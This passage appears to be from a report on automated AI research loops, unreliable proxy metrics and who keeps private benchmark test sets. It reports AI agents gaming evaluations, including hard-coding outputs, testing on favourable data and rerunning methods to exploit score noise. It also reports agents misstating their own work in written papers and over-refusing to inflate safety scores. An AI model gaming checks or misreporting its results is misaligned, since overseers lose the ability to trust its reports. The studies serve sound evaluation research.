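| Sigmoid Attention | 2.4% higher | 16 points lower |
| SSMax | 3.0% higher | 6 points lower |
| AttnRes | 13% higher | 6 points lower |

Of the three failures, Sigmoid Attention looks the mildest by loss but is by far the worst by accuracy. It changes how the model weights earlier tokens when predicting the next one. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch between loss and accuracy only in changes to that attention step, and considered the AttnRes result consistent with its higher loss. Loss may therefore be useful for comparing learning rates but much less so for comparing new forms of attention. Autoresearch allows both kinds of change and uses the same metric to evaluate them.

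### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

Optimizing several measures at once is one way to find changes that carry over. Chen and colleagues tested this in an August 2026 study for Anthropic. They studied ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing training methods for a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor.

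The agents optimized three to five public benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − original model's score) / (perfect score − original model's score)

It then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of these n fractions. Fractions of 90%, 30% and 0% have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, while a method that closes 40% on all three benchmarks scores 40% either way. An agent therefore gains nothing by doing very well on one benchmark if it makes no progress on another.

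The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test examples. They also did not know that each failure had a further benchmark. For hidden instructions, this benchmark tested models that use software tools, a format missing from the benchmarks the agents optimized.

On all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied the leading method with the best hidden score to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. This check has a small weakness because the hidden benchmark had already helped to choose the method. Petri, an automated audit, provided a cleaner test. In it, one AI model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods improved on the original models in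 almost every setting. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for hidden instructions and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

Results were very different when the agents optimized a single benchmark. One team worked only on Open Prompt Injection, a test of resistance to hidden instructions, and closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that it had not optimized, its winning method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three more teams each optimized one benchmark of harmful requests and improved their scores on it, but each team's average change on the three benchmarks it had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

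In two of those three teams, methods that made the model refuse too much scored far higher than the rest. A model can score well on HarmBench by refusing nearly everything, though it would then be useless in practice. Methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on that benchmark on average, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed.

### The best of about 150 methods

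Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 AI safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues warn that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards.

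Chen and colleagues' benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. With scores near 50% and independent errors, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would score about nine points too high on one such benchmark, though averaging over several benchmarks reduces this. Some agents exploited the remaining noise on purpose. Of the 39 methods that the researchers classed as cheating, 26 reran an existing method in the hope of a higher score.

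*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) measured the effect by retraining. An agent had searched for settings for a network that solves a physics equation, and its best result by one measure had an error of 0.00066. In ten retrainings with the same settings, the error was higher every time, but the average was still more than a hundred times smaller than the baseline's.

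The audits of the Anthropic methods also show a large real gain, but the gain from the last part of the search is doubtful. For hidden instructions, a method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered the audit rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the middle method did slightly better than the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it is unclear whether the last part of the search achieves anything.

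The study's check for side effects was also weak. The evaluator rejected a method only if the modified model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions fell clearly below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this usually required a drop of 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but if the methods had no effect, the chance of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. That figure is approximate, since all ten runs used the same questions and some shared a starting model. Even so, the methods probably had a side effect that the check missed.

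Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the audits, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a better result than the weak-to-strong study got on a production model, where the gain was within the noise. But the agent optimized the audit score directly, so the 65% is not the result of an independent test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

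### Scientific models with a sealed final test

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could improve published models in fields such as chemistry, ecology and astronomy. In a pilot, they gave an agent the original code and data for 12 tasks and let it report its own results. It gamed the evaluation on five of them, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or by writing the final outputs directly into the program.

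The main study used 20 benchmarks, rebuilt so that each published result could be reproduced, and removed the test data from the agents' environment. Each agent had eight processors for 12 hours and only the training and validation data. A separate evaluation agent ran the submitted models on the test data, and an auditing agent read the logs. The auditing agent found no cheating, and three different auditing agents agreed when they rechecked half of the runs. Because the new protocol changed several things at once, the repaired code and clear metrics may have reduced cheating as much as withholding the test data did.

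At least one agent beat the published model on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average, and OpenAI's Codex by 4.4%. Most of the gains came from familiar engineering, such as tuning the learning rate or enlarging the model. On a benchmark for detecting cones on Mars, Opus replaced the original detector with another standard one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4. On a power-grid benchmark, it added a version of the evaluation metric to the training objective and cut the error by 64.4%.

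These are real improvements on unseen test data, and a scientist could use the better models. They are weaker evidence on whether the agents found methods that will help elsewhere. A gain can also depend on the period the data came from. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compared coding agents on a task with yearly data, the agents' gains over the starting code shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

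A gain can disappear on new tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) followed up three modified coding agents that had each led a screening test. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. The paper does not count the 4.10-point gain as an improvement because it failed a statistical test across different software projects.

### Expert judgement of agents' papers

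Much research has no score to optimize, so some studies ask experts to judge the finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage for each question, computing credits and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

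The agent did all the engineering without help, but both authors rejected the result, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, but it dismissed them after testing on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. It asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times and never got an acceptance. It usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of redesigning the experiments. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the usage budget unused.

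The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so a fault in the original setup is a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method over anonymous peer review because peer review is noisy. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

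*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study led from Carnegie Mellon University, used explicit conditions instead of an overall verdict. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each follow-up would have to establish. The agents saw these conditions in advance. About half of the follow-ups had no single number to improve. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition.

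Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, mostly because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), reviewers found 58 of 64 self-assessments by the agents too lenient.

Scientists set the standard, but an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, applied it. GPT-6 Astra was also the agent with the best record, passing the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model, which passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, so the exact number of failures depends on the judge.

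Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. The agents had rarely invented results, and there were almost no signs of deliberate cheating, such as training on test data. In a research loop that works from written summaries, a correct number attached to the wrong experiment can mislead the next round even when the scorer is secure.

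A paper's polish can hide these faults. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers and scored them with an AI reviewer that read only the text. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 estimated for human submissions to a top machine-learning conference. But the AI reviewer barely distinguished good human papers from bad ones, scoring accepted papers 0.25 points above rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points above.

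Reviewers that could also see the code and logs lowered Claude Code's average score by 0.85 points. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the files themselves, they found results that did not match the underlying outputs in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They judged that none of the 117 papers would be accepted at a leading conference.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

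Software benchmarks have a clearer standard of success, but passing tests is only part of what a fix must do. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem in an open-source project and runs tests on its fix. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models, without knowing who had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one.

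Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 points below their benchmark score on average, and roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

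Some of the rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to solve the problem or broke something else, and only these show that the tests missed errors. A research loop that optimizes a coding agent's SWE-bench score would therefore not reward readable code or some kinds of correctness. METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would revise a fix after a review, so better instructions might close much of the gap. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

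### Run time and computing cost

Loss, test results and reviewers' marks are proxies for the goal. Run time and computing cost are much closer to it, because a laboratory saves money whenever the same work takes fewer processor hours. If a program is faster in actual use and its output is still correct, there is no need to test further whether the gain carries over.

Most loops speed up only part of a program, however, which limits the saving. If a part that takes a fraction f of the total time becomes s times as fast, the new total is

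1 − f + f/s

times the old one. Suppose a kernel takes 20% of a training run. Making it twice as fast shortens the run by 10%, and making it ten times as fast shortens it by 18%. No improvement to that kernel can save more than 20%. This is why a large speedup in isolation can be a small one in use even when nothing has gone wrong. The kernels that Srikanth and colleagues placed inside real training programs did worse still, since many crashed or lost more than half of their advantage.

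Agents also misread their own timing results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from eight runs in which agents tried to set new records in the NanoGPT speedrun. Of the experiments that agents described as improvements, only 16% beat the run's best result so far, but agents built on 91%. Some of the experiments that set no record may still have improved on an older version, which the 16% figure would not include. Of the claimed improvements in a chip-design task with a hidden grader, 29% were records, and agents built on 52%.

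Few people need the small model that speedrun entries must train, so a record is mainly useful as a proxy for how much the same methods would shorten the training of much larger models. The optimizer retests suggest that part of such a speedup will disappear at that scale. Karpathy's 11% gain on nanochat was already measured after an increase in model size.

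## Who keeps the private test set

In most of the studies described so far, the researchers who ran the agents also kept the held-out test. A laboratory that wants outsiders to believe its results needs a custodian to store the private test set and control who runs it. Custodians differ in which leaks they can prevent and in what they would gain from a high score.

### How a private test leaks

| Step | What the custodian does | What can leak |
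|---|---|---|
| Writing | Hires people to write tasks and answers | Authors keep copies, and whoever pays may receive the tasks |
| Storage | Keeps the files | Staff, contractors and owners can read them |
| Running | Sends each task to the model | The developer of a hosted model receives the tasks, and a model with web search can pass them on |
| Scoring | Compares the model's output with the answers | The answers, if the model can reach them or if an outside AI judge receives them |
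| Publication | Reports results | Information about the tasks, and much more of it if the custodian reports each task separately |
| Retirement | Replaces the set and may release the old one | The style of the old tasks, which the replacements may share |

Running the test is the hardest step to secure. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the custodian has to send the questions there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the developer then receives them in plain text. A developer that kept them could later work out the answers without seeing the answer key. Custodians avoid this with open-weight models by running them on their own machines. For hosted models, they usually rely on a contract that forbids the developer from storing the prompts. Trask and colleagues warn that questions can still end up in later training data by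 accident.

Publishing results leaks less information, but no custodian can avoid this leak entirely. An overall score on 120 tasks reveals at most 6.9 bits, while a list of which tasks the model solved reveals up to 120 bits. The total grows with every model the custodian tests.

### The developer as custodian

A developer that keeps its own private test set sends nothing to anyone else. It can test unreleased models at any stage of training, as often as it likes, and it can build a scorer that returns results within seconds. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment worked this way. No outside custodian currently offers a comparable service to a research loop.

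The drawback is that one company writes the test, trains the model and decides which results to publish. Its staff may copy test questions into training data by mistake, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened. Outsiders also cannot see how many versions the company tried before it reported one, which was the complaint about private testing on Chatbot Arena. These problems are manageable when a company is deciding whether to keep a change, because it gains nothing by fooling itself. They matter more when the same score supports a public claim.

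### FrontierMath and OpenAI

An independent group can hold the test while a developer pays for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, this way. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems, for which it was to receive only the statements.

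Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for this permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, and Epoch has since acknowledged that it should have told them.

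Epoch had only a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems, as Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He added that OpenAI fully supported the holdout. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its o3 score accurately. But in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout.

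The argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to pay for the benchmark. Epoch approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. The holdout is a reasonable safeguard against the simplest failure, training on the solutions, but a weaker one against subtler failures, because a company that has the problem statements could solve the problems itself or write similar ones for training.

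Fifty problems are also too few to reveal a modest leak. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is about 7 points. A difference of less than about 15 points between its score on these problems and its score on the 250 that OpenAI holds in full could be chance.

### ARC Prize's three tiers

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks for AI, takes donations from AI laboratories but keeps ownership of its tests. Its ARC-AGI puzzles require a model to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, or, in ARC-AGI-3, to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets:

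- Public tasks, which anyone may download and train on.
- A semi-private set, which it uses to score commercial models through their developers' servers.
- A private set, which only a few trusted parties can access and which decides its prize competition.

ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden test sets, semi-private and private, with 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". In the 2025 contest, the live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize released the private scores once, after entries had closed. ARC Prize cannot use the private set to test the leading hosted models, because that would mean sending the tasks to outside servers.

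ARC Prize requires every developer it tests on the semi-private set to agree to retain no data. It still expects some leakage over time, which it says is why the set is called "semi-private". It replaces the benchmark about once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher, and a leak would tend to widen the gap.

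To protect its private test set, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic required the model's users to accept 30 days of data retention, as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. By late July, it was giving a figure of about 20% for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports, so it had evidently found a way to test at least some of them. Protecting a test set this strictly can leave the public without an independent score just when a new model is attracting the most attention.

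Donors get no access to the hidden sets and no say over what ARC Prize tests or when it publishes. Staff with a stake in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about it, and a panel of three academics reviews the testing policy, but not each result. The foundation tells developers that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. This limit protects the test, but it also prevents developers from using the test to guide a research loop.

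ARC Prize seems to apply some of its rules loosely. It caps an evaluation at $10,000 per run, yet it lists each of its runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at more than $17,000. It calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free computing credits from laboratories, so it may have paid less than the listed amounts. It also bases each score on a single run.

### The custodian's choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which a model remembers only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarize long conversations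 instead of cutting them off.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
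| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 points, more than the 30.2% that had put Claude Opus 5 in first place in July. The better result also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Under the Provider Adapter harness, reasoning effort hardly mattered.

OpenAI had argued for such a change five weeks earlier. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model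 produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI's own products use the new settings, so OpenAI considers them the better guide to real use.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. The scores are misleading only when someone compares them across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

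A research loop that is allowed to edit its agent's harness could produce a jump of this size without any change to the model. That would be a real improvement if the goal is a better product, but not if the goal is a better model. A custodian can prevent this confusion by freezing the harness before the search begins and stating which harness produced each score. ARC Prize now reports scores for the two harnesses separately.

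### Companies and governments as custodians

Commercial benchmark firms can pay for new tests from sales instead of depending on one sponsor. Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks in fields such as law and finance, lists proprietary benchmarks and invites readers to contact it for access. Such a firm has a motive to protect its questions because their secrecy is part of what it sells. If access includes the questions, though, each sale exposes them to more people.

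The firm's customers may also include the developers it ranks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a widely quoted index of model quality, tested Claude Fable 5 for Anthropic before release and announced on launch day that the model ranked first, with 64.9 points. ARC Prize refused Anthropic's terms for the same model, but a firm that relies on early access has something to lose by refusing. This does not suggest that the score was wrong.

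A government institute does not need the developer's money, and it can handle tests that would be dangerous to publish. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has private prompts for eliciting harmful content from a model. The UK's institute has taken part in a trial of methods for testing a developer's model without revealing the questions. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to develop secure evaluation methods. AgentScout (2026), a news-summary site, reported in April that the partners expected to begin pilot tests in the third quarter of 2026.

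The institutes' interest in safety and security also limits their usefulness here. A government has good reason to keep a private test of whether a model helps people make weapons, but much less reason to keep one of whether a new optimizer speeds up training. Like any other tester, an institute also exposes its prompts to the developer when it tests a model hosted on the developer's servers.

### Running the test in a sealed environment

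A technical answer is to bring the model and the test together in a place that neither owner can look into. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that encrypts everything it holds in memory with keys that even the computer's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use one:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognize the chip's signature.
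2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key for encrypting its memory. It also computes a hash of each layer of software it loads.
3. The chip signs these hashes. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
4. The developer sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted on the way.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results that both parties approved, and shuts down, which destroys the key.

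The cloud company that owns the computer could read the contents only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. The software remains a weak point, since an approved program could copy the questions out. Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out lines if an automatic check shows that those lines call only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere.

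OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. The pilot used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

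In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot evaluation of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private test prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditor, tested the model on reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed those prompts. Singapore's institute then tested the same model on its own set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

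The pilot's main result is that two organizations agreed to the procedure and it ran. Trask and colleagues report no safety scores, and their figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from an earlier Nvidia measurement. They also acknowledge three gaps. Google's model depends on proprietary code that the team could not rewrite using open functions, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or check all of it. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code to confirm what it does. Finally, Google's own services sign and verify the enclave's report.

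These gaps matter more together. The scheme assumes that the cloud company has little reason to spy on the parties, but in this pilot the cloud company, Google, also owned the model. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google, though far less than if it had sent the prompts to an ordinary Google server. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce that dependence.

The pilot also used only one processor, while leading models need many linked together. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for deeper tests, describes the underlying hardware as ready for use. The extra layer that would let evaluators examine a model's internal signals without copying the model still has to be built and tested.

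An enclave secures only the step in which the code runs. It would also slow down a research loop whose agent keeps writing new model code, because both parties must approve code before it runs. A 28-minute approval takes longer than five autoresearch experiments. This delay would hardly matter for one final test after the search has ended.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Independent evaluators can also work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give them access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. They could then see how a laboratory builds and uses its tests, which no outside custodian can.

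Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organization SecureBio is also an evaluator.

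OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the voluntary White House accord it signed in September.

Control over publication has been the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but it reserves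 the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

The companies' worry about trade secrets is genuine. The two sides also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare laboratories by the same standard.

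Communicating with outside evaluators can also be risky for staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

The stated purpose of the announced arrangements is to assess risk, and none gives an outsider custody of the tests that a laboratory's research loops optimize. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes that evaluators check developers' claims about loss of control. But the pledged access covers training and evaluation as well as deployment, so an embedded team could probably examine a loop's scorer if the laboratory agreed.

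Apollo Research's argument for giving evaluators early access also applies to research loops. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Similarly, testing the finished model cannot show which of a loop's promotions were false or how many candidates it tried. An evaluator with the logs could count the candidates, confirm which harness produced each score, and keep a final test set that the loop never queries. Laboratories would give up little secrecy, since the evaluator would need to publish only whether the claimed gain held up.

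## Whether new evaluations can be made fast enough

Even a well-kept private test eventually has to be replaced because scores reach the maximum. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute this to models becoming more capable and benchmark items probably ending up in their training data. With automated research loops, tests need replacing sooner, because the loops may improve models faster and they query tests far more often than people do.

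### A simple balance

A test stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it, its answers leak, too many of its items prove faulty, or a search has queried it so often that its scores are unreliable. New tests are being made fast enough if a replacement is ready by the time the first of these happens.

The number of people needed to keep up is

people = (N × h) / (s × w × L)

N is the number of sound items in a test, h the hours of human work per draft item, s the share of drafts that are sound, w the hours each person works per week, and L the test's lifetime in weeks.

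Suppose a laboratory's loops send 20 finished candidates a week to a private test of 500 tasks, and the laboratory retires the test after 200 submissions, which takes ten weeks. Suppose also that experts have 30 hours a week to write and check draft tasks, and each draft takes ten hours. These figures are only for illustration. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | People needed |
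|---|---|
| Every draft is sound | 17 |
| Only 60% of drafts are sound | 28 |
| Loops submit twice as often, so a test lasts five weeks | 56 |
| AI tools cut the human work per draft from ten hours to two | 12 |

Whether new evaluations can be made fast enough depends on which speeds up more, the research loops or the test-writing. The laboratory can also extend L by revealing less about each submission, as the Ladder and REUSE do.

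Quick tests and expensive tests tend to stop being useful for different reasons. A validation loss that takes five minutes to obtain still has plenty of room to improve, but an automated research loop can overfit to it by querying it hundreds of times in two days. A benchmark that costs thousands of dollars per run gets few queries, and models usually solve it before repeated queries lead to overfitting.

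### How long recent tests lasted

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two of the problems are public, and Epoch AI scores models on the other 48. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the best score that month as 6.3% (three problems), by OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, GPT-5.2 Pro 15 and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.

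In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on a corrected version of Tier 4 with 41 private problems, which corresponds to 40 correct answers (97.6%). Tier 4 was therefore nearly solved about 14 months after its release.

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that FrontierMath's makers expected models to saturate the benchmark within a year or two. At the time, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record with 50% on the easier tiers. Astra nearly finished the hardest tier less than eight months after the article, somewhat sooner than the makers had expected.

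The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was nearly saturated in about five months, depending on the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's launch on 25 March 2026. By 3 September, Astra had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% on the Standard harness, where there is still room for progress.

ARC Prize also misjudged what would stay hard. It expected that models might solve the games but need many more actions than people. Astra, at maximum effort and with its own memory features, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

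These lifetimes overstate how long the tests could guide a search, because only problems on which a candidate and the incumbent get different results help to compare them. There are very few such problems early on, when a model solves three of 48, or at the end, when it solves 40 of 41. Tier 4 could have distinguished moderately better research agents from worse ones mainly in the period of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, when the best model solved a third of its problems.

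Leaked answers probably did not cause the rise, at least up to GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Training on the solutions would have produced the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model did solve more of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, 52% against 42%, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

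Epoch AI has released a new mathematics test about every seven months: FrontierMath in November 2024, Tier 4 in July 2025, a set of unsolved research problems in January 2026 and another in September. That interval is half as long as models took to use up Tier 4. In late November 2026, the September set was still the newest benchmark listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page. ARC Prize said in September that it was exploring questions for its next benchmark, such as how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, but it announced no replacement for ARC-AGI-3.

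### Errors that surface late

A test can also fail because its answers are wrong. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it changed the set as follows:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
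| Problems after | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and at release Epoch AI estimated that only 7% were faulty (Epoch AI, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). The correction came 19 months after the benchmark was announced and less than three months before Astra nearly finished Tier 4, so researchers had a corrected Tier 4 for only a small part of its useful life.

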